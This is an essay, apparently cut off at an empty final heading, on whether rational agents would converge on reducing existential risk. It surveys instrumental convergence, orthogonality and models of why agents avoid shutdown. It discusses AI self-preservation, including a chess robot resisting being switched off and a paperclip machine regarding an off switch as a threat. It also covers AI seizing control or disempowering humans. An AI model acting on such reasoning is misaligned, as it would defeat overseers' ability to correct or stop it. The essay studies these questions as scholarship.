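# Whether rational agents would converge on reducing catastrophic and existential risk as a shared value

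## The argument from vulnerability and the terms it uses

The argument from vulnerability is that rational agents would converge on reducing catastrophic and existential risk, whatever else they want. An agent here may be a person, a government, a civilisation or a machine. Almost any goal takes time to achieve, and agents cannot pursue their goals once they no longer exist, so they have a reason to avoid destruction. Agents with nothing else in common might therefore share the value of reducing these risks.

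This argument is reconstructed from work on existential risk, game theory and the motives of advanced artificial intelligence. No known text states the whole argument.

Suppose three civilisations live around neighbouring stars. The Counters want to compute as many digits of pi as they can. The Archivists want to keep a complete record of their ancestors' songs. The Gardeners want to cover dead planets with forest. None cares about the others' projects, and none wants safety for its own sake. But a large enough stellar explosion nearby would end all three projects, any civilisation could ruin itself in a civil war, and any might one day build a weapon that reaches the others. Would they work together against these dangers, and would they ever come to want safety for its own sake?

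### Agents and their goals

In this argument, a rational agent chooses the means it expects to serve its goals best, whatever those goals are. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls roughly the same skill "intelligence", because some philosophers take "rationality" to require more than prediction, planning and the choice of means. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with ordinary concern for his future pains and pleasures, but none for those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but observes that such a man could still be an excellent planner.

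The thin notion of rationality matters because a thicker one could settle the question by definition. If a rational agent must see and obey moral truths, and one of those truths is that extinction is bad, then rational agents agree about extinction. The more interesting claim is that agents with no moral insight would also agree.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental reason for doing something is that it helps with a goal. The Counters want digits as a final goal and electricity for instrumental reasons. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, such as staying in existence, because those means help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes how someone watching aliens can recognise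 a strategy as useful without knowing what it is for, because so many possible goals would lead to it.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence arguments tend to imagine an optimiser with one overriding goal. Organisms instead have many partial values, each of which responds to its own kind of situation, and these values often conflict. The values that a language model picks up from human texts are just as mixed. This is a good objection to the prediction that an agent will sacrifice everything for one goal. It seems weaker against the claim that agents have a reason to survive, since an agent with forty partly inconsistent goals needs a future for nearly all of them. The objection does make it less certain that the agent will act on that reason every time.

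### Why agreement on final goals would be surprising

Bostrom pairs instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal. He pictures intelligence and final goals as independent axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. For example, a highly intelligent agent could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

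Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked. Bostrom finds support in David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, as long as an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced.

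If the orthogonality thesis is true, the Counters and the Gardeners could know all the facts, understand each other perfectly and still want digits and forests respectively. More intelligence would not bring their goals closer. Anyone who expects agents to converge on a final value therefore has to name another cause, such as a common history, a selection process that removes agents with other goals, or agents' deliberate changes to their own goals. The thesis rules out none of these, because it is a claim about which agents could exist and doesn't settle which ones will exist and last. It also allows agents with different final goals to converge on means, which is why so much of the argument from vulnerability relies on means.

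### Catastrophic and existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk's scope may be personal, local or global. Its intensity is "endurable" if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, or "terminal" if the harm annihilates them or cripples them for good. Car theft is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. A conventional world war would be global and horrible, but Bostrom counts it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

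An existential risk is one whose bad outcome, in Bostrom's words, "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A catastrophic risk is one of very great damage from which recovery may be possible.

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe solely as the destruction of humanity's "longterm potential". Its forms include extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia with no way out. An agent can therefore survive an existential catastrophe. An agent that wants only to stay alive need not be much concerned about a permanent dystopia, but one with almost any goal beyond survival has reason to fear it.

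How to measure the loss is also an open question. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether to define existential catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability. Suppose a plague leaves a few thousand Gardeners alive. A great future is still possible for them but now very unlikely, so they have kept most of their potential and lost most of their expected value. An agent that chooses by expected results would want to prevent the plague under either definition.

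A harder problem for the argument is whose potential counts. Bostrom's definition refers to life from Earth and Ord's to humanity, though Ord would include any new moral agents that humans create. Convergence Analysis, in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, notes that moral agents might also arise independently, from another species on Earth or around another star. It considers a definition in terms of all value in the universe but decides against it. It accepts an odd result of the narrower definition, that an existential catastrophe might in theory not be bad at all if someone else made good use of the space that humanity left.

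The end of the Archivists would be an existential catastrophe for the Archivists, but the Gardeners may be indifferent to it or see it as an opportunity. Bostrom's later definition, which *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* sets beside his first, refers to the potential for "desirable future development", and agents with unrelated goals will not agree on what is desirable. If the Counters turned every planet in reach into calculating machines, they would have achieved their goal completely, while the Gardeners would be living in Ord's unrecoverable dystopia. All three civilisations could therefore endorse "reduce existential risk" while each meant something different by it.

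### Three sources of danger

A cosmic risk comes from nature, and no agent intends it. An asteroid impact is the standard example. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives an estimate of about one impact every half a million years for bodies at least a kilometre across. He thought human extinction would probably take a larger body, three to ten kilometres across.

Internal instability is the risk that an agent or a civilisation fails from within, through corrupted goals, faulty changes to itself or civil conflict. Bostrom describes a civilisation that builds a superintelligent machine and mistakenly makes a minor goal the machine's supreme goal. When its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

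An agent faces an adversarial risk when another agent might destroy, disable or subjugate it. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, describes civilisations that can destroy each other and cannot be sure of each other's intentions or future strength. Under the hypothesis he sets out, each civilisation does best to hide and to strike first at any other it finds. Thomas Hobbes expected much the same of people without a government.

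These classes overlap. The mathematical machine begins as an internal failure by its makers and becomes their adversary once it is running. The distinction is still worth keeping because other agents play a different role in each class. For example, a neighbour could help deflect an asteroid but may be the source of an attack.

### Three terms from game theory

An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, in which no agent would do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for every agent.

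In a prisoner's dilemma, each agent does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Two rational agents therefore both refuse, and both end up worse off than if they had both cooperated.

In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each agent does best by cooperating if the others do too, but does badly if it cooperates alone. Everyone cooperating is an equilibrium, and so is nobody cooperating. Which one the agents reach depends on what they expect of each other.

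We cannot tell which of these games agents are in just from knowing that they all fear destruction. Naudé finds that the meeting of two civilisations closely resembles a prisoner's dilemma. *Competitively irresponsible* (2025) models a more familiar case, in which rivals develop a valuable technology that might "blow up", and the most reckless developer gains a large advantage. A high degree of recklessness is a robust feature of equilibrium in this model, even when all the players would lose much more from being wiped out by the technology than they would gain from winning.

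### The argument in seven steps

With these terms the argument goes as follows.

1. An agent's goals depend on what happens in the future.
2. It can achieve them only if it survives, or if it leaves successors with the same goals.
3. It knows that something could destroy it.
4. So it has a reason to reduce the risk of its own destruction.
5. Other agents are in the same position, and they face some of the same risks.
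6. Agents reduce those risks better together than alone.
7. So rational agents will hold risk reduction as a shared value.

The opening steps are the least controversial, though they have exceptions. Step 1 does not apply to an agent whose only goal is to finish something this afternoon. Step 2 mentions successors because an agent needs somebody, not necessarily itself, to carry on its project. For example, if the Gardeners could be trusted to go on computing pi, the Counters would have less to fear from their own extinction.

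Step 4 relies on destruction being permanent. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) treats the exhaustion of an agent's resources as an "absorbing" state, meaning that no later move leads out of it. An agent that enters such a state loses what it had and everything its later moves would have gained, whereas an agent that loses half its wealth can try to earn it back.

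But step 4 gives the agent a reason to be safer without specifying how, and one way to be safer is to get rid of other agents. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) conjectures that for almost any very specific objective, there is a high chance that some other agent will work against it. On this view, powerful agents that are certain of their objectives and always want more of them will disable or disempower others in all or almost all cases. The Counters fit that description exactly. A companion conjecture is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will leave others alone unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture has been proven, but if the first is even roughly right, some agents can accept steps 1 to 4 and then do the opposite of what step 7 predicts.

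Step 5 is ambiguous, because agents may face the same *kind* of risk or the same event. An asteroid on course for the Archivists' home does not endanger the Gardeners, even if the Gardeners face asteroids of their own. At most it gives the two a reason to exchange telescope designs or promise each other help. An exploding star that would sterilise both systems gives them a stake in the same outcome. Step 6 depends on the particular danger. Two civilisations can plausibly watch the sky better than one, but it is much less clear whether an outsider can do anything about a civil war. If the two civilisations are a danger to each other, acting "together" can only mean an agreement on restraint that both sides believe.

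### Three conclusions of rising strength

Step 7 conflates three conclusions that need different support. The weakest is that each agent has some reason, possibly a very small one, to reduce the risks to itself. Steps 1 to 4 are enough to establish this.

A stronger conclusion is that all agents have reason to cooperate on some risks. This requires steps 5 and 6, and it also depends on which game the agents face. Agents who trust each other will cooperate in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they will not unless something changes the incentives, even if they fully understand that cooperating would make them all safer.

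Steps 1 to 6 do not establish the strongest conclusion, that all agents come to value risk reduction for its own sake. The steps are all about means, and under the orthogonality thesis an agent can keep its final goals however good it becomes at choosing means.

One way to tell the last two apart is to imagine that the Gardeners become invulnerable to explosions, attacks and internal failures. If they had joined a common defence only to protect their forests, they would stop contributing to it, or contribute only in exchange for the benefits they still received. If they had come to value reducing risk for its own sake, they would go on protecting the Archivists.

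The texts closest to the whole argument mostly argue only for cooperation. Sotala and Gloor make a parallel claim about suffering risks, which are outcomes with severe suffering on an astronomical scale. They write that preventing such outcomes is "the common interest of many different value systems". That claim concerns overlap among existing values and does not require anyone to acquire a new one. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay on norms that might hold among distant civilisations, includes caution about irreversible losses in a minimal set of norms, but its case for that caution is also instrumental.

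The closest match is Neyer (2022), *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, an essay about an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities at or above the human level. The essay responds to a formal model in which agents never lose by gathering more resources and so take them from everyone around them. The agent in that model knows the whole universe, exists apart from the resources it owns and never sees anything decay. Neyer, who had worked on the reliability of data centres at Google, objects that a real machine depends on power plants, chip makers and repair crews, that parts of it keep breaking, and that it cannot be sure where its dependencies end. A machine that overestimates how much of the world it needs forgoes some resources and may fall behind a rival, but one that underestimates this may consume something it needs and die. Overestimating is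 therefore the safer error, and Neyer concludes that the machine would support all the complex agents around it.

Commenters on the essay did not accept this. Donald Hobson replied that an AGI would soon replace its human suppliers with machines of its own design. He also found it strange that Neyer's machine would rely on humans, whose goals are quite different from its own, but see an exact copy of itself as a dangerous competitor. Richard Ngo thought the argument applied to killing humans suddenly but not to replacing them gradually, and he noted that rulers who needed cheap labour had often enslaved people instead of treating them gently. Neyer answered that humans are hard to beat on cost because they repair and reproduce themselves almost for free, but he was willing to limit his claim to how a machine would behave until it could replace humans.

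This concession also matters for agents other than machines, because a reason to protect others that comes from depending on them lasts only as long as the dependence does. Ngo suggested that the most interesting version of the argument would specify which capability an AGI has to invent before breakdown stops being a serious risk to it.

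## How general and how strong the reason to survive is

Neyer's machine would protect its suppliers only because it had a reason to keep itself running. According to steps 1 to 4, nearly every agent has such a reason. Even critics tend to accept some version of this claim, but they dispute how many agents it covers and how much an agent would give up for its own safety.

### The chess robot

A robot whose only goal is to play good chess has a reason to stop people from switching it off, if it understands that it can't play chess while it is off. It has this reason even though its goal doesn't mention survival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who gave this example, called such tendencies "drives" in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and argued that they would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design.

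Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that is present unless something explicitly counteracts it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on his website, keeps the same qualification. A robot would let its designers turn it off if, in addition to its other goals, they gave it a strong enough goal of obeying them.

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower has to resist. Most people have good instrumental reasons to fill in their tax returns, he observes, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He argues that an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future has a reason to survive, because in many scenarios it could then help bring the goal about. He concludes that even agents that place no final value on their own survival would care about it "to some degree" under "a fairly wide range of conditions". This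 conclusion is modest, since it leaves out some agents and some situations, and "to some degree" could mean very little.

Step 3 also requires the agent to recognise the danger. A chess program with no representation of its off switch can't try to stop anyone from using it. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising their instrumental reasons, so step 3 is more likely to hold for a civilisation with astronomers than for simple machines or animals.

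### What counts as promoting a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that convergence arguments are incomplete until someone explains what it means for an act to promote a goal. For example, wanting to stay dry gives nobody a reason to open an umbrella full of holes, because opening it would not promote that goal. He considers accounts on which an act promotes a goal by affecting its probability, and accounts on which the act has to fit the goal. He argues that neither kind supports Bostrom's more alarming claim that almost any goal would give a superintelligent agent a reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources.

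Sharadin's target is resource hoarding, and survival looks like an easier case. But we still have to decide what to compare survival with, which is why step 2 mentions successors. If the Gardeners would compute pi just as fast as the Counters, then on a probabilistic account the Counters have no reason to survive for the sake of pi.

Sharadin also groups Bostrom's argument with older arguments from shared needs. On a common reading of Immanuel Kant, people with limited powers will sometimes need help whatever they want, so they all have reason to want a world in which people help one another. John Rawls similarly thought any reasonable person would want certain goods, whatever their idea of a good life, and he used this to argue for principles of justice. Bostrom also starts from shared needs, but concludes that they lead to conflict rather than cooperation. The argument from vulnerability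 resembles Kant's, but it has to work for agents much stranger and less needy than those Kant had in mind.

### Agents with random desires

Bostrom's claim is about "a wide range" of goals, which is vague. One way to make it precise is to draw an agent's goals at random and see what the agent does. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* does this for an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. Each possible world gets a random number for how well it would satisfy her. The numbers are independent of one another and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as the same distance below it. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected satisfaction. Gallow counts a kind of act as convergent, in a weak sense, if Sia is more likely to choose it than she would be if she picked at random from the available acts.

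When Sia has only two acts to choose from, she is never more likely to favour one than the other, because for every set of desires that favours the first act, there is an equally probable set that favours the second by the same amount. So if she must make a single choice between living and dying, and we know nothing about what she wants, we should assign a probability of exactly one half to her choosing to live.

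This sounds wrong, and readers have said so. Gallow replied to one of them online that humans can want to die, or to have never been born, and that he therefore lets Sia have desires about worlds in which she is dead, some of which she may like very much.

Gallow does find some weaker tendencies. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of a gamble is an average over many worlds, and averages of random numbers bunch around the middle, whereas a guaranteed outcome is more often very good or very bad. When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, the best one is likely to have an extreme value, so she chooses guaranteed outcomes disproportionately often. She also leans towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that will give her more choices later.

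The preference for having more choices later comes closest to a preference for survival. Suppose that dying leads to one outcome, while surviving lets Sia pick any of three others. If her values for the four outcomes are random and independent, there is a three in four chance that her favourite is one she can pick only if she survives. With ten outcomes to pick from, the chance is ten in eleven. Gallow warns that a bias towards having more choices later differs from a bias towards survival, though the two may overlap in particular decisions.

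This result shows that a desire to survive can't be derived from rationality alone, but it may not undermine step 4, because real goals have a structure that Sia's desires lack. The Counters, for example, value a world with a trillion digits slightly less than a world with a trillion and one, and in nearly all worlds with many digits, somebody spent a long time counting. If an agent values similar worlds similarly, and its goal is a long project that it carries out itself, its desires are not independent of its survival. Gallow acknowledges that training an agent for a task might make it more likely to want that task, but he sets this possibility aside to examine the argument from complete ignorance.

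### Survival as a larger set of options

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also uses random goals, but his result is more favourable to the idea that agents have a reason to survive. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. At any point it can choose among lotteries, each of which gives every outcome a probability. Tarsney defines having more power as having a wider range of lotteries to choose from. He assumes that the agent maximises expected value, that it is not completely indifferent between outcomes, and that we have no grounds for thinking it favours any particular outcome.

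A dead agent can only do nothing, so it gets one lottery over outcomes. A survivor could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can choose from others as well, so its best option is at least as good as the lottery it would get by dying. A random agent is therefore more likely than not to choose survival. Often the survivor can also shift the probabilities a little in any direction from where its death would have left them. In those cases, almost every agent strictly prefers to survive, and would give up something or take a small enough risk to do so.

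Tarsney and Gallow differ on whether a living agent can reproduce the effects of its own death. Tarsney thinks it can, but admits that this takes some idealisation. An idle survivor still occupies space, uses energy and frightens its neighbours. If the Archivists would dismantle their weapons only after the Counters had gone, the Counters could not get them to do so by idling. An agent that wants to be dead cannot get what it wants by idling either. So Tarsney's result seems right for agents that are indifferent to their own existence in itself, which is the kind Omohundro and Bostrom have in mind.

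An agent may prefer survival to death and still be willing to gamble with its life. Tarsney shows that no ranking of situations by power can predict every choice of an agent with unknown goals. For example, an agent might have to choose between two paths, each of which could lead to any of four outcomes. On the first path, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. On the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving one sixth for each of the others. An agent that likes three outcomes and hates the fourth should take the first path, which lets it guarantee a good outcome, because the second would leave a one in six chance of the bad one. But an agent that likes only one outcome should take the second path, which gives it a one in two chance of that outcome instead of one in three.

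Tarsney distinguishes agents that are "easy to please" from agents that are "hard to please". If the Gardeners are easy to please, content with almost any future that contains forests, they will devote a lot of resources to avoiding the worst outcomes. If the Counters are hard to please, caring only about the remote chance of turning a whole galaxy into computers, they may accept a lot of danger to get it. Tarsney also thinks convergence is more predictive for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power than for agents with many strong rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

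Alexander Turner and colleagues give another mathematical argument, which relies more directly on counting. They model being shut down as a state that leads only to itself. They then shuffle an agent's rewards among the states and show that most of the resulting agents do at least as well by avoiding shutdown, because states with more options are more often best.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, answers with an invented place called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to enter it. Anyone who finds this absurd will probably say that a sensible agent would not care how many sheep-counting states there are, since they are all much alike. But then the number of states should not have mattered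 in the case of shutdown either. Counting Sia's three outcomes against one has the same problem. Tarsney's basic argument avoids it because the survivor has the dead agent's lottery plus some others, and the argument does not depend on how many others there are.

Thorstad adds that shuffled values are poor evidence of how real agents behave. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Agents learn their values, and learning makes some arrangements of values more likely than others.

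His broader complaint is that defenders of convergence show that something would help an agent and then conclude that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Gallow makes the same distinction when he says that becoming a billionaire would be useful to him but not worth the time. Both are mainly arguing against the prediction that machines will disempower humanity. Step 4 requires only that an agent have a reason to protect itself, and an agent can have that reason and still decide that acting on it would mean giving up too much.

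### Agents without the usual reason

Gallow imagines that Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. She has to survive until the milk arrives, but has no reason to survive after that. Bostrom points out that an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking that there really are 32, though the benefit of each further check falls steeply. If checking sacrifices nothing it cares about, the agent has a weak reason to keep existing long after it has made the paperclips.

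Other agents don't mind being replaced. Software agents might copy themselves or change bodies, and Bostrom suggests that a key part of survival for them would then be the continuity of their goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives an extreme case, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goals destroys itself to leave the stronger one in charge. The argument from vulnerability still applies to replaceable agents, but only to large dangers. An agent with a thousand copies can ignore an accident to one of them, but it still has to worry about anything that would destroy them all.

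The hardest exception is an agent that wants a catastrophe. If Sia's only goal is to kill herself and she gets the chance, she has no reason to hesitate. An agent that wants to destroy everyone is worse because it has a reason to survive, at least until it succeeds. It will hide from danger, repair itself and avoid wars it might lose, all of which makes its neighbours less safe. So an agent can satisfy steps 1 to 4 and still have no reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe for others.

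### How much is safety worth?

A simple model gives some idea of how strong the reason to survive is. Suppose an agent gains one unit of value for each period it survives, and faces the same risk *r* of permanent destruction in every period. It survives the first period with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up these probabilities over all periods gives an expected value of (1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 10% the agent can expect 9 units, and at 5% it can expect 19.

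So an agent that permanently halves a 10% risk gains 10 units, more than its whole future was worth before. If it halves the risk for only the first period, it gains half a unit.

| Risk per period | Expected value | Gain from halving the risk permanently | Gain from halving it for the first period only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 49 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 0.5 |

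The last column does not depend on the risk. An agent that survives the first period gets that period's unit of value plus the same expected future as before, for a total of 1/*r*. Halving the first period's risk raises the chance of surviving it by *r*/2, so the agent gains *r*/2 times 1/*r*, or half a unit. A higher risk gives the agent more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to protect, and the two effects cancel. Removing all the risk from the first period would gain the agent only one unit, so it should never give up more than one period's value for a single period of perfect safety.

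In an earlier paper, *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad used this result to argue that high existential risk doesn't make reducing it astronomically valuable, although people who think the risk is high often conclude that it does. In his model, the same high risk means that humanity probably has a short future anyway. The model assumes that every century is equally valuable, that the risk stays constant, and that our efforts lower it only in the present century.

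Each assumption matters a great deal. Many people who work on existential risk, including Ord, think humanity is in an unusually dangerous period that could end. If the risk is 10% now and 0.1% in every later period, the agent's future is worth 900 units, and halving the present risk alone raises this to 950. The gain is 50 units instead of half a unit. Thorstad accepts that reducing risk would again be highly valuable if the dangerous period were brief, but he doubts we have good grounds to expect the risk to fall so far so soon.

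The value of each period might also grow. If the first period is worth one unit, the second two, the third three and so on, then halving a constant 10% risk for the first period gains 5 units. Some protection also lasts, which is the assumption behind the third column of the table. A rational Gardener would give up far more for a shield that works forever than for a patrol it has to hire again every year.

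Impatience weakens the reason. If the agent counts each period half as much as the one before, its future is worth about 1.64 units at a 10% risk and 1.81 at 5%. Permanently halving the risk therefore gains it 0.17 units, instead of the 10 it would gain without discounting. Such an agent might still spend resources on protecting itself once the distant future arrives. Bostrom makes a similar point about expansion into space, where discounting shrinks the present value of the resources used for a probe launched in 100 million years as much as it shrinks the value of what the probe will bring back. But an impatient agent will do badly against dangers that need preparation long in advance.

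An agent can have reason to spend heavily on safety even if the future at stake is not astronomically large. The economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from what people already give up to avoid dying. In the United States, a life is commonly valued at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. For someone with forty years left, a 1% risk is an expected loss of 0.4 years, so this implies a value of about $250,000 per year of life.

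Jones calculates that spending about 5% of national income a year to remove a 1% risk could be worthwhile if the danger is likely to arrive within two decades. He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He concludes from a fuller model that spending at least 1% of national income a year on the risk from AI can be justified even if people place no value on future generations. If extra spending hardly lowered the risk, however, the same people would do better to keep the money.

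## Similar aims and shared aims

Even if every agent would give up a great deal for its own safety, they may not all want the same outcome. In the sixteenth century, Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V had the same kind of desire, since each wanted Milan for himself, and they fought wars over it. Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason*, recalls a pledge attributed to Francis: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also".

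Kant criticised the idea that the desire for happiness could be a universal moral law just because everyone has it. Each person wants his own happiness, he argued, so people's desires have different objects and agree only by accident. He expected "the extreme opposite of harmony" if everyone treated such a desire as a law.

In modern terms, the two rulers' aims were agent-relative. An agent-relative aim, such as "that I survive", refers to the agent who has it. An agent-neutral aim, such as "that intelligent life survives", is the same state of the world whoever has it. One way to tell them apart is to replace "I" or "we" with a name. The Counters' aim "that we survive" becomes "that the Counters survive", and the Gardeners' becomes "that the Gardeners survive". These are different aims, because either could be fulfilled without the other.

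Only one ruler could have Milan, but several civilisations can survive in the same galaxy. Sometimes agents even need each other to survive, as when two people in a leaking boat both have to bail. But each still aims at their own survival, so if the boat will soon hold only one of them, they become rivals without either changing what they want.

Kant also thought that even if all finite rational beings agreed completely about what gives them pleasure and pain, and about how to get the one and avoid the other, their agreement would still be contingent. He compared such principles to the advice that someone who wants bread should build a mill, which is useful to anybody who wants bread but gives nobody a reason to want it. Step 4 of the argument from vulnerability looks like similar advice. Kant allowed that a rational being might want others to be happy, but he denied that we can assume every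 rational being does. He looked for agreement in the form of the moral law instead, and Alan Gewirth later argued that an agent must universalise the claims it makes for itself. Both require reason to do more than choose good means.

### Whose catastrophe?

Bostrom (2013) points out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that nothing counts as a risk until we choose a standard for evaluating outcomes. That standard could be one particular agent's preferences, so "reduce existential risk" is not necessarily an agent-neutral aim, although it sounds like one because it doesn't mention anyone in particular. Bostrom uses an ethical standard because he wants to know what society's priorities ought to be.

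Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes by whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest feasible control over nature. Humanity might die out first, or survive without ever reaching it. It might reach it in a way that wastes most of the value it could have achieved, or reach it safely and ruin its prospects afterwards. He argues that we can recognise extinction and permanent stagnation from the facts alone, but need a value judgement to recognise a wasted or ruined future.

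This matters for the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose people build one, and it kills them and fills the reachable universe with paperclips. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, and "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. The machine might well fit this definition, in which case humanity in Bostrom's sense has neither died out nor stagnated. The paperclip future is then a catastrophe only because it is a terrible use of mature technology, and the machine would not agree that it is terrible.

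The humans and the machine could both sign a declaration in favour of reducing existential risk. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the humans end up in control of the future, a 30% chance that the machine does, and a 10% chance that an asteroid destroys them both. If each side counts every future it doesn't control as a catastrophe, the humans face a risk of 40% and the machine a risk of 70%. A stronger off switch that raised the humans' chance of control by 20 percentage points, and lowered the machine's by the same amount, would cut the humans' risk to 20% and raise the machine's to 90%. The humans could then accurately call the switch a safety measure, while the machine could accurately call it a threat to its existence.

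Deflecting the asteroid helps both the humans and the machine if its 10 percentage points are divided in proportion to their existing chances. The humans' risk then falls to about 33% and the machine's to about 67%. But if the machine would run the asteroid defence and could use it to take over, all 10 points go to the machine and the humans' risk stays at 40%. In that case, humans who think a universe of paperclips is as bad as one of rubble have no reason to help. So a danger that would destroy two agents gives them a common interest only if each expects that removing it would improve its own chances of getting the future it wants.

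This example assumes that control is all or nothing. A machine that would be nearly satisfied with one galaxy of paperclips could leave the other galaxies to the humans, and both sides might avoid what each regards as a catastrophe.

### Losses for nearly every goal

Some events would be losses for agents with almost any goal. Bostrom mentions a phase transition of the vacuum, a change in the physics of empty space that could start in a remote galaxy and spread until it reached us. He also allows for catastrophes of "cosmic scope", which would destroy the ability of our part of the universe to produce any intelligent or self-aware beings, leaving nobody there to pursue any goal.

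The agreement weakens as the events become more specific:

| Event | Counters | Archivists | Gardeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All usable energy and matter disappears | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| A stellar explosion sterilises all three systems | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Technology stops advancing for good | Large loss | Little or no loss | Some loss |
| The Gardeners die out | Possible gain | Indifferent | Loss |
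| Somebody erases the oldest songs | Indifferent | Loss | Indifferent |
| Computers cover every planet | Success | Loss, unless the computers store the songs | Loss |

The most severe events destroy things that almost any project needs, such as energy, matter and somebody to do the work. Even these events are not losses for a few unusual agents, those that want a catastrophe or have already finished their only project.

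Agreement about the top rows may also be of limited use. We know of no defence against a vacuum transition. Bostrom thinks natural dangers account for very little of the risk of human extinction over the next century or so, and he expects most of it to come from human activity, especially new technology. A new technology usually affects both who controls the future and whether anyone survives, so it is more likely than an asteroid to divide agents.

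### Are shared means universal values?

Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, describes convergent instrumental goals as "the architecture of universal values" and hopes to base peace between humans and machines on them. Most readers of Bostrom, by contrast, treat instrumental convergence as a warning about AI.

Morris argues that any system able to form and pursue its own goals has three basic needs. It must have autonomy, meaning internal processes that distinguish it from its surroundings, it must keep acquiring knowledge so that it can adapt, and it must persist. Each of these requires the other two. Morris does not count power as a basic need, since it is useful only in certain settings.

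In Morris's account, humans fight over resources partly because they are heterotrophs, organisms that must consume other organisms for energy. Plants and other autotrophs make their own food and compete less violently. Morris expects a sufficiently rational AI, once free of the habits it picked up from humans, to become a "superautotroph" that supplies its own energy, prefers stability and fights only when threatened. She describes the framework as theoretical and speculative.

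As with Kant's two rulers, similar aims are not necessarily shared aims. Every system may need to persist, but each needs only *itself* to persist, and one system can often gain autonomy by taking it from another. Morris's own account allows for this conflict, since the superautotroph would preserve humanity unless humans threatened the conditions for its existence, autonomy or learning. That gives humans a good reason to avoid threatening it, but it makes humanity's survival conditional on the machine's.

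Morris also proposes that, to get along with an AI, we should treat the priorities it shows in its actions as its values. This is practical when we can't see inside the AI, but it treats means as final goals. By this standard, the Counters value power stations only until they find a better source of energy. Convergence on persistence and knowledge as means also can't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about final goals, though Morris suggests it does.

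Morris's best argument concerns knowledge, which one agent can usually have without depriving another of it. Humans know what it is like to see a blue sky. A machine can't check from outside whether its own experience, if it has any, contains the same insight, so it can't tell what it would lose by replacing us. Because extinction is irreversible, Morris concludes that preserving humanity is the safest policy. She adds that coercing people would spoil the independence that makes their knowledge worth having.

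This resembles Neyer's argument from uncertain dependencies, and it gives a curious machine some reason for caution. A paperclip maximiser, though, values knowledge only as far as it helps to make paperclips, and it may reasonably doubt that human impressions of the sky will help. Even a very curious machine might be content to keep a few thousand people on a reserve. Self-sufficiency removes one motive for taking energy from others, but it also removes the dependence that gave Neyer's machine a reason to protect them. Even trees, Morris's model of peaceful competition, shade their neighbours as they grow taller to reach more sunlight.

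### A moral route to agreement

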